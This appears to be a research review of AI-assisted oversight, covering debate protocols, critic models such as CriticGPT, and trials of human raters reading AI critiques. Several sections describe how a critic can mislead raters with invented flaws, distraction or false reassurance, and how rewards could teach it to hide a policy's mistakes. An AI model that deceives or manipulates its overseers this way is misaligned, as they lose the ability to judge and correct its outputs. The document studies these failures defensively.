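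Without stability, the protocol still keeps a prover from benefiting from dishonesty, but it may reject a correct argument. It therefore limits overselling but risks underselling answers that depend on delicate reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that software could check mathematical proofs, leaving the protocol for conclusions that rest on many pieces of evidence.

The guarantee also holds only on average over questions, and the computation the estimator needs grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each round. The proof that a good estimator exists constructs one using the true answers. Nobody can run that construction, so training would have to find a good estimator some other way. Three of the researchers found an error in the main theorem of an earlier version of the paper and fixed it by changing the definition of stability. The result applies to idealized debaters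 and has not yet been tested with real models.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the estimator with an opponent who can either show that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case the prover loses, or pick a subclaim to examine. Suppose the prover says that two-thirds of the papers in a field support a claim, when most do not. At least a quarter of the papers counted as support must then be misdescribed, so ten random checks of those papers will catch at least one about 94% of the time. If the prover claims only 50 supporting papers out of 99, a single misdescribed paper could change whether a majority supports the claim, and a random check might have only a 2% chance of finding it.

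This protocol works for each question, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. But Li and colleagues also prove that if a protocol can use human judgment only by asking for verdicts, the number of verdicts it needs grows roughly as $\rho^d$, where $d$ is the number of rounds. When every step is essential, that amounts to checking the whole argument. Better debate rules cannot avoid this growth unless researchers assume something more about how people judge.

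### Telling a true criticism from a false one

These protocols all end with a person who judges the last claim correctly, but a rater reading a critique may not be able to do that. Saunders and colleagues concede that a misleading critique of a good answer may be indistinguishable from a good critique of a poor one. For example, two economic forecasts, one sound and one not, might each come with a critique saying that the forecast ignores the effect of interest rates. If the rater cannot work out how much interest rates matter, she cannot tell the two cases apart. Whether she doubts both forecasts or trusts both, she will be wrong about one.

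In their trial of AI assistance, the researchers partly avoided this problem by having people write summaries with a deliberate flaw and record what it was. They could then count how often raters found it. This method can show whether raters accept a true criticism, but not whether they reject a false one.

When most answers are right, even a fairly accurate critic may object mostly to right ones. Suppose 90 out of 100 answers are right, and a critic objects to all 10 wrong answers and to 20% of the right ones, which is 18. Almost two-thirds of the 28 answers it criticizes are then right. A rater who cannot check the objections would make 18 mistakes by rejecting all 28 answers and 10 by accepting them.

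Saunders and colleagues also tried having a model do the checking. Given pairs of summaries, one honest and one deliberately misleading, their model wrote several critiques of each summary and scored how helpful a person would find them. They then chose the summary whose best critique scored lower. This method picked the honest summary less reliably than the model's direct estimate of whether each summary had a flaw, and writing more critiques did not close the gap. The researchers suspect that the helpfulness score favored nit-picking over serious objections. A human rater could make the same mistake, since a critique of a good summary can be true without being a reason to reject it.

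## What raters did when they were shown AI critiques

Saunders and colleagues found in a 2022 trial that people who read AI critiques of summaries noticed more flaws and gave lower ratings. Some of the summaries had planted flaws, which help show whether these people judged better or only became more doubtful.

### Reviewing summaries with eight critiques

The raters were contractors whom OpenAI paid by the hour. Each saw a passage of very roughly 1,500 to 3,000 words, a question about one aspect of it, and a summary that answered the question. In an example from the project's data, the summary described a story as set in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the setting is a video game.

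The raters had to write as many different critiques of the summary as they could, reading only as much of the passage as they needed. They also rated the summary from 1 to 7, with 7 meaning perfect. They had no time limit.

The model wrote some of the summaries. One group of people wrote the rest, trying to summarize well in some and to mislead in others. Six raters who hadn't read the passage before worked on each question, one for each combination of summary and help.

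Raters in the assisted groups saw up to eight critiques written by the same model that wrote the model-generated summaries. The software removed duplicates and sorted the rest by the model's estimate of how helpful each one was, which raters also saw. Raters could adopt a critique with one click and then edit it, but they edited only 15.3% of the ones they adopted.

| | Without AI critiques | With AI critiques |
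|---|---|---|
| Model's summaries in which raters found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Mean rating of the model's summaries | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Misleading summaries in which raters found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Share of raters' critiques of misleading summaries judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

Raters found about 50% more flaws when they were shown AI critiques, and most of the critiques they submitted came directly from the model. The extra flaws were mostly minor, but raters also found more major and critical ones. In an earlier run, raters wrote an average of 0.74 critiques per summary without help, 1.06 when they saw four AI critiques and 1.31 when they saw eight, and took about six minutes in each case. We would expect this pattern if the AI critiques pointed out real flaws, but also if raters agreed with a fixed share of whatever they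 read.

### Why the planted flaws matter

The people who wrote misleading summaries tried to include a severe flaw that would take a reader a long time to find, such as a missing important detail or a statement that contradicted the passage only by implication. They later checked whether each rater had found that flaw and judged whether the rater's other critiques were valid.

Raters' success at finding the planted flaw rose by 18 points when they were shown AI critiques, about two and a half times the standard error. This is good evidence that they caught real flaws they would otherwise have missed. If the AI critiques had only made raters harsher, they would have complained more but been little more likely to name the planted flaw. If raters had adopted everything the critic wrote, they would have named the planted flaw whenever it did, but they would also have adopted its mistakes. That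 should have lowered the share of valid critiques, because in a separate comparison the model's critiques were helpful less often than critiques by people. The share barely moved, from 73% to 71%.

However, raters also wrote more invalid critiques with AI help, because the total rose while the share that were valid held steady. The figures in the table imply about 0.23 invalid critiques per misleading summary without help and about 0.39 with it. An invalid critique does little harm when the summary really has a severe flaw, but it may lead a rater to reject a sound summary. The trial could not count these false rejections because the honest summaries had no gold labels.

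Raters still missed the planted flaw 55% of the time with help, even though the writers had not designed those flaws to get past this critic.

Saunders and colleagues were cautious about the result. Their critic had learned from critiques written by the same group of contractors, so it was unlikely to raise a point that none of them could have thought of. The researchers describe its effect as helping the contractors be more careful. They also warn that the gains might not carry over to harder tasks, since summaries were fairly easy to judge.

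### Choosing between two answers

Saunders and colleagues began with comparisons between answers, the kind of judgment that RLHF usually relies on. They asked individual raters to choose between answers, with and without critiques, and scored the choices against the combined verdict of five unassisted people.

Critiques written by people made the raters significantly more accurate. Critiques written by the model produced gains too small to distinguish from noise. The researchers dropped this design and switched to counting flaws because detecting an effect would have taken too much labeling.

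The scoring may have hidden some of the critiques' benefit. If a critique exposed a flaw that all five unassisted people had missed, a rater who acted on it would have been marked wrong. But human critiques were scored the same way and still produced a clear gain, so the model's critiques were probably just not good enough yet.

### CriticGPT

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, reported on CriticGPT, a critic that OpenAI built from GPT-4 to review code. The earlier critic had learned by imitating human critiques. CriticGPT learned through RLHF, mostly on programs with planted bugs:

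1. A contractor takes a program written by ChatGPT, edits in a subtle bug, and describes the bug as if reporting it in a code review.
2. The contractor checks that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts. (The researchers did not strictly enforce this.)
3. The contractor ranks several critiques of the altered program, three of them by models and one based on the contractor's own description.
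4. The rankings then train the critic by the usual RLHF steps, with a reward model and reinforcement learning.

In one example, a function was supposed to return several separate empty lists. The contractor changed it to return the same list several times, so that editing one would change them all.

CriticGPT was trained on human approval, like the policies it was meant to help supervise, so it could have learned to write critiques that merely sound expert. The planted bugs made this harder, because a contractor who had planted a bug could see at once whether a critique named it. Contractors agreed more about which critique was better when they had a description of the bug, and critics trained without planted bugs did much worse in automated tests.

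McAleese and colleagues tested the critic on planted bugs and on natural bugs that an earlier rater had caught in code written by ChatGPT. They compared it with contractors from the group that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and typically spent about 50 minutes on a review.

CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. The researchers attributed this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, but also to the difficulty of the bugs and the contractors' limited knowledge of particular software libraries. On natural bugs, other contractors preferred CriticGPT's critique to a human one 63% of the time.

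In the team condition, contractors began with CriticGPT's comments already filled in. They often kept a comment unchanged or deleted it, but less often added one of their own. Their critiques were less likely to omit a clear and severe problem than those of contractors working alone, but no less likely than CriticGPT's own. The contractors helped mainly by removing bad comments, since the teams produced fewer trivial complaints and invented bugs than CriticGPT did alone, though more than unassisted contractors.

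So the contractors could filter the critic's claims to some extent, but they found few additional flaws themselves. A rater who works this way will usually miss whatever the critic misses.

Contractors preferred critiques written by a person working with CriticGPT to those written by an unassisted person 60% of the time. OpenAI's public summary of the work, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), describes this as people with help outperforming those without it 60% of the time. But a preference between two critiques does not show how often raters judged a program correctly. Every program in both test sets had a bug, so these tests also could not show how often CriticGPT would persuade raters that a correct program was wrong.

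McAleese and colleagues did measure verdicts in a smaller experiment where the correct answers were known. For hard programming-contest problems, they paired a solution that passed the official tests with one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution and could not run the code. One group also saw an AI critique of each solution.

The critiques did not significantly help. The researchers suspect this is because they had to sample many solutions to find pairs that people struggled to tell apart, while the critic got only one attempt at each solution. If so, critiques may also fail to help raters in RLHF, where training in effect searches through many answers for ones that raters approve. The critic was an early version that did not search through alternative critiques before choosing one, so a critic with more computing power might have done better.

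The best test would be to train one policy on verdicts raters reached with AI critiques and another on verdicts they reached without them, then compare the programs the two policies write. McAleese and colleagues considered this too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better policy, but noted that a critic might introduce consistent new biases into raters' verdicts and make training worse.

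### The audit of "flawless" answers

The same researchers ran a version of CriticGPT on a large set of ChatGPT training answers, mostly not code, that one rater had called "flawless". Whenever CriticGPT flagged a possible problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with access to the critique.

When contractors saw CriticGPT's objections to "flawless" answers, they said in 24% of cases that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers similarly poorly only 6% of the time. The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had objected to, while the 6% covers "flawless" answers in general, so the difference doesn't show that reading a critique made contractors four times as likely to spot a serious flaw.

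Suppose CriticGPT objected to a quarter of the answers, including every one that a second contractor would have marked down without its help. Out of 1,000 answers, unassisted contractors would mark down 60, all of them among the 250 that CriticGPT objected to, so they would mark down 24% of those 250. CriticGPT would then be good at choosing which answers deserve a second look, but reading its critiques would have no effect on the contractors.

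At the other extreme, the answers CriticGPT picked might have been no worse than the rest. Unassisted contractors would then have marked down 6% of them, and the critiques would account for the other 18 points. We still would not know how many of those extra markdowns were correct, because a contractor might have recognized a real error after reading about it or accepted a confident complaint about a sound answer.

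To separate these effects, the researchers would have needed a second group to rate the same selected answers without critiques, which would show how much the critiques changed people's ratings. They would also have needed gold labels for those answers to tell whether the critiques made the ratings more accurate.

The audit offers some evidence that contractors did not blindly accept critiques. In 76% of the cases, they read a critique that claimed a problem but did not say that it substantially lowered the rating. Contractors were also more likely to find a problem when the researchers prioritized critiques that the reward model scored highly, which supports the more modest use of critics to decide where raters should spend their time. OpenAI said in 2024 that it was starting to build similar critics into its RLHF labeling process.

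### Code reviewers who start from an AI review

Later trials found smaller gains or none, though they differ in what kind of help people got. In code review, the clearest result comes from Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*. They planted 48 issues in 12 short programs, ranging from duplicated code and misleading documentation to errors in logic. Twenty-nine people, all but one of them working developers, wrote the 72 reviews in the analysis, divided equally among three conditions:

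- **No help.** Developers wrote their review from scratch.
- **A GPT-4 review.** Developers started from a real AI review, which they could edit, cut or add to.
- **A complete review.** Developers started from a review that named every planted issue. They believed an AI had written it, but the researchers had written it and had ChatGPT rephrase it.

Developers who started from the GPT-4 review kept most of its comments and reported an average of 11.8 issues, compared with 7.7 for developers without help. But most of the additional issues were minor, and both groups found a median of 50% of the planted issues. In one case, GPT-4 suggested adding comments to code that was already easy to understand and missed a bug where the code used base 8 instead of base 16.

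The GPT-4 reviews identified an average of 42% of the planted issues before the developers began. The unassisted group found half of all the planted issues. If the developers given GPT-4 reviews had found half of the issues GPT-4 missed, their total would have been about 71%. That estimate is probably too high, because the issues GPT-4 missed may have been harder than average. Still, Tufano and colleagues conclude that the reviews drew developers' attention to the lines GPT-4 had commented on and away from the rest of the program.

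A rater who spends her time on the problems the critic mentions will have less time to find the ones it misses. This is the danger in the earlier example, where a critic improves average accuracy but also makes overselling easier. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing developers the AI review only after they have submitted their own, so that it adds to their search without replacing it.

The study is too small to rule out that the GPT-4 review halved or doubled the odds of finding a planted issue, judging by the standard error. The complete review had a much clearer effect: developers who received it usually reported all the planted issues. They took no less time than the other groups, partly because they had to check the comments against the code. So developers were willing to accept true criticism from what they took to be an AI, but every comment in the complete review was true, and we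 can't tell from this result what they would have done with convincing false ones.

Later studies in companies have looked at newer tools, but mostly at what developers prefer or do. In a field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar, *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) compared AI reviews shown at the start with an assistant that developers could question on demand. Developers generally preferred to start with the AI review, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. Starting with the AI review seemed to narrow the search in Tufano and colleagues' experiment, so developers may not prefer the arrangement that best helps them find flaws.

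*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests (proposed code changes). Developers acted on many of the automated comments but also complained of faulty and irrelevant ones, and the average pull request took longer to close. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 89% of developers said they check whether AI comments on the code they review are valid. People may check less thoroughly than they report, and checking the comments cannot uncover a bug that none of them mentions.

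### Fact-checking with gold labels

The largest of the newer trials, reported in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), asked people to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. The study had gold labels for 1,918 sentences. Its AI fact-checker broke each sentence into claims, searched the web, quoted evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. When the verdict was negative, its output amounted to a critique with sources.

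The fact-checker was right about 87.7% of the sentences, while individual raters without help were right about 75.1%. But on 280 sentences where its confidence was low, the fact-checker got only 60.5% right, and the raters did better. The researchers wanted to know whether an adviser less accurate than the raters could still help them on these harder cases.

The raters were split into ten groups averaging 72 people each. One group had no help, and the others saw different parts of the AI fact-checker's output. On the 280 sentences, raters without help were right 69.3% of the time. Those who saw the search results and quoted evidence, but not the AI's reasoning or verdict, were right 73.3% of the time. No other form of help significantly improved accuracy.

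Splitting the results by whether the AI's verdict was correct shows why. When the AI was right, raters who saw the evidence, the reasoning and the verdict were right 86% of the time, compared with 71.3% for raters working alone. When the AI was wrong, they did significantly worse than raters working alone, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled. Raters who saw only the evidence improved to 79.3% when the AI was right and did no worse when it was wrong (64.0%, compared with 61.5% alone).

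The four-point accuracy gain was modest, and it did not last. When the researchers later returned to the same pool of raters, unassisted accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The evidence no longer made a significant difference on the hard sentences. Showing raters the full output, including the AI's verdict and confidence, now made them significantly less accurate than when they worked alone.

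Jain and colleagues also propose accepting the fact-checker's verdict when it is confident and asking people to judge the remaining sentences. Using the majority verdict of several people on those sentences, this method was right 89.3% of the time when people had no help and 91.3% when they saw the evidence. But the people who saw the evidence took part in a later round, so some of the gain may have come from practice. In the final round, practiced raters without help brought the combined accuracy to 90.3%, about half of that gain.

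Recchia and colleagues also found it hard to help people check a model that is usually right. In a second experiment, all participants could research GPT-4's long answers online, and one group also received guidance from GPT-4 on how to check its claims.

### Better critics and shared opinions

These results could partly reflect the limits of older AI critics. GPT-4 missed more than half of the planted issues in Tufano and colleagues' programs, and today's models are far more capable. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) examines newer models' criticism of harder work. Forty-five scientists evaluated reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals, comparing human reviewers with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro.

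The models raised more significant issues than the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. Of GPT-5.2's points, 60.0% got a fully positive evaluation, compared with 48.2% of the best human's. But the best human's points were factually correct 92.3% of the time, 6 to 10 percentage points more often than the three models' points.

Newer critics can therefore find important problems even in difficult scientific work, which removes one likely cause of the weak results with GPT-4. The study did not test whether people judge the papers more accurately after reading these reviews. A critic that is usually right and raises serious issues could help raters a great deal, but its occasional false claims would also concern serious issues, and few raters would have time to check them.

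Raters who read the same critique may make the same mistakes. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a test in which four people rated a machine-learning paper after reading one AI critique of it. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people are far too few to establish an effect, and the closer agreement might mean that the critique was right. The researchers raise the possibility of anchoring, where people stay close to the first opinion they read.

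Agreement of this kind would weaken majority voting, a common safeguard. Developers often collect several verdicts on an answer and take the majority, because different people's mistakes partly cancel out. In Jain and colleagues' first round, this raised the accuracy of unassisted raters from 75.1% to 80.6%. Voting still helped when raters shared the same search evidence, raising accuracy on the hard sentences from 75.1% to 84.5%. But it can't correct a wrong verdict if a critique leads most raters to it.

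## How a critic can mislead the rater it assists

A critique can lower a rater's accuracy by inventing a flaw, exaggerating a trivial one, drawing her attention away from a serious one, or reassuring her that a flawed answer is fine. Invented and exaggerated flaws mostly make her mark down sound answers, which increases how far a critic can undersell an answer. Distraction and reassurance mostly make her approve flawed answers, which increases how far a critic can oversell one.

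### Four misleading critiques of one program

One program that McAleese and colleagues gave CriticGPT to review is a short function by ChatGPT that should open only files inside a folder named `/safedir`. It works out the requested file's full path and checks that it starts with `/safedir`. But the path of a file in a separate folder named `/safedir-private` starts the same way, so the function opens that file too. Suppose a rater has to judge both this function and a sound version that compares complete folder names.

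A critic might invent a flaw in the sound version by claiming that the path `/safedir/../private` gets around the check. In a path, two dots mean "go up one folder", and attackers often use them to get around such checks. This fails here because the program resolves the dots before it checks the path. A rater who tries it will see the program block the path, but one who can't run the code may well reject a sound program.

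Exaggeration is harder to catch. CriticGPT found the real flaw in ChatGPT's function, but it also warned that opening files only for reading "could create unintended vulnerabilities or restrictions". The task had not asked for a function that could change files. If a critic made this complaint about the sound version, the rater could confirm from the code that it opens files only for reading, but she would still have to work out for herself that this doesn't matter.

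A distracting critique of the flawed program might contain only fair comments, such as that its error messages reveal too much and that it returns nothing when a file is missing. The rater checks both, takes off a point, and runs out of time before she tries a folder with a similar name. In the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, AI reviews narrowed developers' search in this way, and developers adopted an average of 89% of the issues the reviews raised. *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025) describes a small trial at the company in which nine developers explained what was wrong with unsatisfactory AI reviews. Two mentioned factual mistakes, and three said the reviews focused on irrelevant areas.

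Finally, a critic might reassure the rater that the flawed function needs no fix because it resolves the path, checks it, and raises an error for outside files. Each detail is accurate enough, and a rater who had vague doubts about the check now drops them. Training can lead a critic to leave a flaw unmentioned like this. McAleese and colleagues found that reinforcement learning alone taught CriticGPT to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. When such a critic raises no objection, the rater can't tell whether the program is sound or has a kind of bug that the critic no longer reports.

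### Longer critiques catch more bugs and invent more

The more claims a CriticGPT critique contained, the more likely it was to identify the real bug, but also to include a trivial complaint or a bug that did not exist. McAleese and colleagues measured this by having contractors score each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it missed a severe problem and whether it contained a fake one.

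The trade-off matters more when raters are short of time. Suppose a rater can check only three claims. One critic makes two claims and includes the real bug 70% of the time, so the rater can check both and finds the bug 70% of the time. Another critic makes five claims and includes the bug 90% of the time. If the rater checks three of the five at random, she has a 60% chance of reaching the bug when it is included, so she finds it only 54% of the time, even though this critic catches it more often.

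To control the length of critiques without retraining the critic, the researchers developed a method called Force Sampling Beam Search:

1. They force the critic to begin by quoting some part of the program and commenting on it, and they collect four alternative critiques.
2. The reward model scores all four. The best two go forward.
3. They force the critic to add another quotation and comment to each of the two, in four versions each. This produces eight new critiques, and the best two go forward again.
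4. After three rounds of additions there are $4 + 3 \times 8 = 28$ critiques. The method chooses the one with the highest value of

$$\text{reward model's score} + \lambda \times \text{number of quoted passages}.$$

The constant $\lambda$ is a bonus added to a critique's score for each comment it contains. Suppose one critique scores 1.0 with two comments and another scores 0.7 with five. With a bonus of 0.05, the totals are 1.10 and 0.95, so the shorter critique ranks higher. With a bonus of 0.2, the totals are 1.4 and 1.7, so the longer one ranks higher. The researchers tried four settings, which produced critiques averaging two, three, four and five comments, and used the four-comment setting for most of their tests. They don't know which setting would give the best verdicts for RLHF.

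Among equally complete critiques, those from the search had fewer trivial complaints and invented bugs. But the search picks the one of 28 critiques that the reward model predicts contractors will like best, much as best-of-16 selection picks among answers. If the reward model overrates convincing but false complaints of a certain kind, a longer search will find more of them.

By removing bad comments from CriticGPT's reviews, contractors achieved a better trade-off between catching real bugs and reporting invented ones than CriticGPT did alone. They still left in some false claims, possibly because these are hard to recognize. When contractors scored critiques, they agreed much more about whether a critique named a known bug than about whether it contained an invented one.

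### Explanations that are convincing and wrong

None of this shows how much a false critique lowers a rater's accuracy. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) measured something close to it. In the study, 80 people each judged 20 claims, half of them true, that other people had written from Wikipedia articles to fool readers. The participants were split into five groups of 16. One group had no help, and another read a short explanation by ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) of why each claim was true or false.

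ChatGPT wrote its explanations from ten Wikipedia passages and judged 78% of the claims correctly. An explanation of why a claim is false resembles a critique of it, and one of why it is true resembles reassurance. The table shows people's accuracy separately for the claims ChatGPT judged correctly and those it judged incorrectly.

| What people saw | ChatGPT's verdict right | ChatGPT's verdict wrong |
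|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| One explanation for each side | 73% | 56% |
| The Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |

Overall, the explanations raised accuracy from 59% to 74%. The passages did about as well (73%) but took people two and a half minutes per claim instead of one. But when an explanation was wrong, people did worse than guessing. They spent about as long on those claims as on the others, so they don't seem to have noticed a difference. Many said the explanation looked convincing or that they knew nothing about the topic and trusted ChatGPT.

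When people correctly rejected a wrong explanation, they relied on a contradiction within it about 41% of the time. In one case, ChatGPT said it was false that Charles Evans Hughes had died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then stated both as fact. Newer models probably contradict themselves less often, and training for approval would discourage the contradictions that raters notice, so this protection may have weakened since 2023.

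Showing both sides reduced the harm from wrong explanations but also removed much of the benefit of right ones. On these figures, showing a single explanation makes people more accurate if the explanations are right more than 60% of the time. ChatGPT was right more often than that on these claims, but a critic might not be on answers from a policy that has learned to exploit the critic's weaknesses.

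People who saw both sides also had to decide which argument was better. For the false claim that Joe Torre ranked third in career wins among baseball managers, ChatGPT's supporting explanation repeated that he was third, and some people believed it. In other cases, ChatGPT failed to argue for its assigned side, so both explanations reached the same verdict, which people then adopted. A more capable model might have argued the false side better.

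ChatGPT's mistakes in this study were accidental, but *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) tested deliberate falsehoods. Its 1,192 participants rated their belief in news headlines before and after seeing an AI verdict. Some saw only a false verdict, and others also saw a false explanation. The researchers produced these explanations by having GPT-3 complete the sentence "This is false because..." for true headlines, and the reverse for false ones. Deceptive systems that gave explanations persuaded people more than honest ones did. This suggests that a false critique can persuade through its reasons as well as its verdict.

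*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) used harder questions, taken from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school but mostly couldn't solve the problems. Each judged eight AI answers, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for correct verdicts. Each group had 25 people. The table shows four of the five groups, with $d'$ calculated from the two approval rates.

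| What people saw with the answer | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| An argument that it was right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |
| The reasoning the model wrote before answering | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |

In Palod and colleagues' study, the model's written reasoning improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, as measured by $d'$, at least as much as the two-sided arguments did. The one-sided argument also helped somewhat, so the figures don't support their conclusion that only the two-sided arguments improved this ability. The two-sided arguments differ mainly in making people more cautious about wrong answers.

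The sample is also small, with about 100 verdicts behind each percentage, so the standard error of a difference between two groups is about 7 points. The one-sided argument raised approval of wrong answers by 4 points, which could easily be chance, and approval of right answers by 14 points, about twice the standard error. So this study gives some evidence that reassurance makes people more willing to approve, but little evidence that it makes them worse at judging.

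Raters can also go wrong by dismissing a critic that is right. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, showed 373 people an AI's verdicts on whether statements were truthful or deceptive. People rejected the verdict more often when the AI was more confident, especially when it judged a statement deceptive. Their changes either lowered accuracy or had no effect on it. Calling someone a liar is more serious than reporting a bug, so raters may not resist critiques of code as strongly. Still, the study suggests that sounding more certain doesn't always make a critic more persuasive.

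### What the critic's training rewards

How often a critic misleads raters depends on its incentives as well as its ability. The table shows which critiques each of four possible rewards would favor for the two file-opening programs.

| The critic earns reward when | For the flawed program | For the sound program |
|---|---|---|
| The rater likes the critique | An objection that looks expert | An objection or a reassurance that looks expert |
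| The rater approves the answer less | The most damaging objection she will believe | An invented or exaggerated flaw |
| The critique names a known flaw | The known flaw, perhaps among many guesses | Anything, unless false claims cost reward |
| The rater approves the answer more | Reassurance | Reassurance |

The 2022 critic by Saunders and colleagues imitated critiques written by people. It had none of these rewards, so it was not rewarded for persuading a rater. It could still make false claims through lack of ability or by copying people's habits.

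CriticGPT's reward came from contractors' preferences, and what people find helpful can be a poor guide to accuracy. In the exam study, when people found the model's written reasoning helpful, they approved 87% of the answers and their verdicts were correct 56% of the time. When they found it unhelpful, they approved 36% and were correct 67% of the time.

Because the bugs were planted, contractors could check each critique against at least one real flaw, but they couldn't use that flaw to judge whether a complaint about another line was false. The reward therefore encouraged CriticGPT to find planted bugs more reliably than it discouraged it from inventing others, and McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that the rate of invented bugs was still quite high.

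A critic rewarded for lowering a rater's approval has no incentive to give false reassurance. It will learn to find real flaws, because a real flaw is often the most convincing objection. When an answer is sound, however, the critic can earn reward only by making a false or exaggerated objection. Raters who can check its claims will limit this, but if they can't, the critic will learn to make good answers look worse than they are.

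Developers can avoid rewarding persuasion by rewarding the critic for naming a known flaw, but they also have to penalize false claims. Suppose the critic gets 1 point for naming the planted bug and loses nothing for false claims. It then maximizes its score by adding every guess that has any chance of being right. If it loses 0.2 points for each false claim, a guess with a 10% chance of being right gains 0.10 points on average and loses 0.18, so the critic scores better by leaving it out. The training set also needs sound answers, or the critic will never learn when to raise no objection.

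Some recent critics learn from known right answers instead of known flaws. *ProCrit* (2026) describes a critic for sarcasm detection that is rewarded for scoring correct draft answers high and wrong ones low. It earns a second reward only if another model visibly improves its draft after reading the feedback, so the critic has less reason to add generic comments.

The last kind of reward depends on the policy's success, so its effect depends on how developers measure that success. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025), the policy revises its answer in several ways after reading a critique, and the critic gets a higher reward when the revisions are preferred to the original. This works well if the preferences track quality, but if they come from raters whom the policy can fool, the critic is rewarded for helping the policy fool them. A critic that shares the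 policy's reward and also advises the rater would be worse still, because hiding the policy's mistakes from her would increase its reward.

Training a critic on a sound measure of success can still produce a poor critic. *Critique-RL* (2025) reports that critics trained only on the quality of the policy's revisions did not become good at telling right answers from wrong ones. Some became too cautious and encouraged the policy to leave its answers alone, while others pushed it to make too many changes. The researchers got better results by first training the critic to judge correctness, then training it to be helpful while preserving that ability. *RefCritic* (2025) combines correctness and helpfulness in one reward.

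*ReCrit* (2026) scores what happens to an answer between a model's first attempt and its attempt after criticism:

$$R = w_1[\text{wrong}\to\text{right}] + w_2[\text{right}\to\text{right}] - w_3[\text{right}\to\text{wrong}] - w_4[\text{wrong}\to\text{wrong}].$$

Each bracket is 1 if that change took place and 0 otherwise. The weights $w_1$ and $w_3$ are the largest, so the largest reward is for correcting a mistake and the largest penalty is for making a right answer wrong.

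Developers could apply the same formula to a rater's verdict before and after she reads a critique. A critic would then lose reward for talking her out of a correct approval and gain it for correcting a mistaken one. This reward fits a critic's purpose better than any of the four in the table, but it requires gold labels, and developers most want critics for answers that don't have them.

### When many raters read the same critic

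Majority voting works less well when a shared critique leads raters to make the same mistakes, and this loss can cancel out the benefit each rater gets from the critique.

Suppose raters working alone are each wrong 30% of the time, independently. The majority of five raters is then wrong about 16% of the time. Now suppose all five see the same critique of each answer, and 80% of the critiques are correct. Each rater is wrong 10% of the time when the critique is correct and 70% when it isn't, or 22% overall. The critic has made each rater more accurate, but the majority is wrong about 17% of the time, slightly more often than without the critic.

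Adding raters widens the gap between the error rates with and without the critic. With 25 raters, the majority is wrong about 2% of the time without the critic and about 20% with it, because most raters follow the critique when it is misleading. Training a reward model on more verdicts doesn't fix this problem either. If the critic regularly overlooks a certain kind of flaw, the verdicts will look like a real preference for answers with that flaw.

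Real raters working alone don't make fully independent mistakes either. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, majority voting raised the accuracy of unassisted raters by 5.5 points. If their mistakes had been independent and equally likely on every sentence, a vote among just three raters would have raised it by about 9 points. Some sentences mislead most people even without an AI, so a critic can also reduce shared mistakes by catching flaws that people tend to miss. It does harm when it causes more shared mistakes than it prevents.

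In a small test reported in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, four participants rated a paper after reading the same ChatGPT critique. They gave it three 5s and a 6, a much narrower range than the original reviewers' 3 to 8. Only two of the four opened the paper, so the other two judged it entirely from the critique. The critique contained no rating, and when the researchers had ChatGPT rate the paper from its own critique, it gave an 8, so the participants didn't simply adopt its opinion.

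The narrower range may have little to do with the critique. The researchers had chosen this paper partly because its reviewers disagreed so much, and four new reviewers would probably have disagreed less even without a critique. If a reviewer working alone had a 50% chance of scoring a borderline paper either 5 or 6, all four would do so about 6% of the time. The paper also has no gold label, so nobody can say which group was more accurate. To find out whether a shared critique causes shared mistakes, researchers would need many answers with gold labels and three groups of raters: one without critiques, one in which everyone reads the same critique, and one in which each rater reads a critique by a different model.

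## One adviser compared with two opposed advisers

A lone critic can invent a flaw in a correct program and go unchallenged, because the rater hears from nobody who would gain by defending the program. Debate adds a second adviser, who argues for the opposite answer. Each adviser does better when the rater stops believing the other, so each has a reason to expose the other's false claims.

Suppose a judge hears only one adviser, who says that a broken program works, and she believes the claim 60% of the time. If a rival adviser exposes the claim in three out of four of those cases, she believes it only 15% of the time. But the rival will argue just as hard against a sound program. If the judge believes the rival's false objections as often as the true ones, debate has made her more doubtful without making her better at telling sound programs from broken ones.

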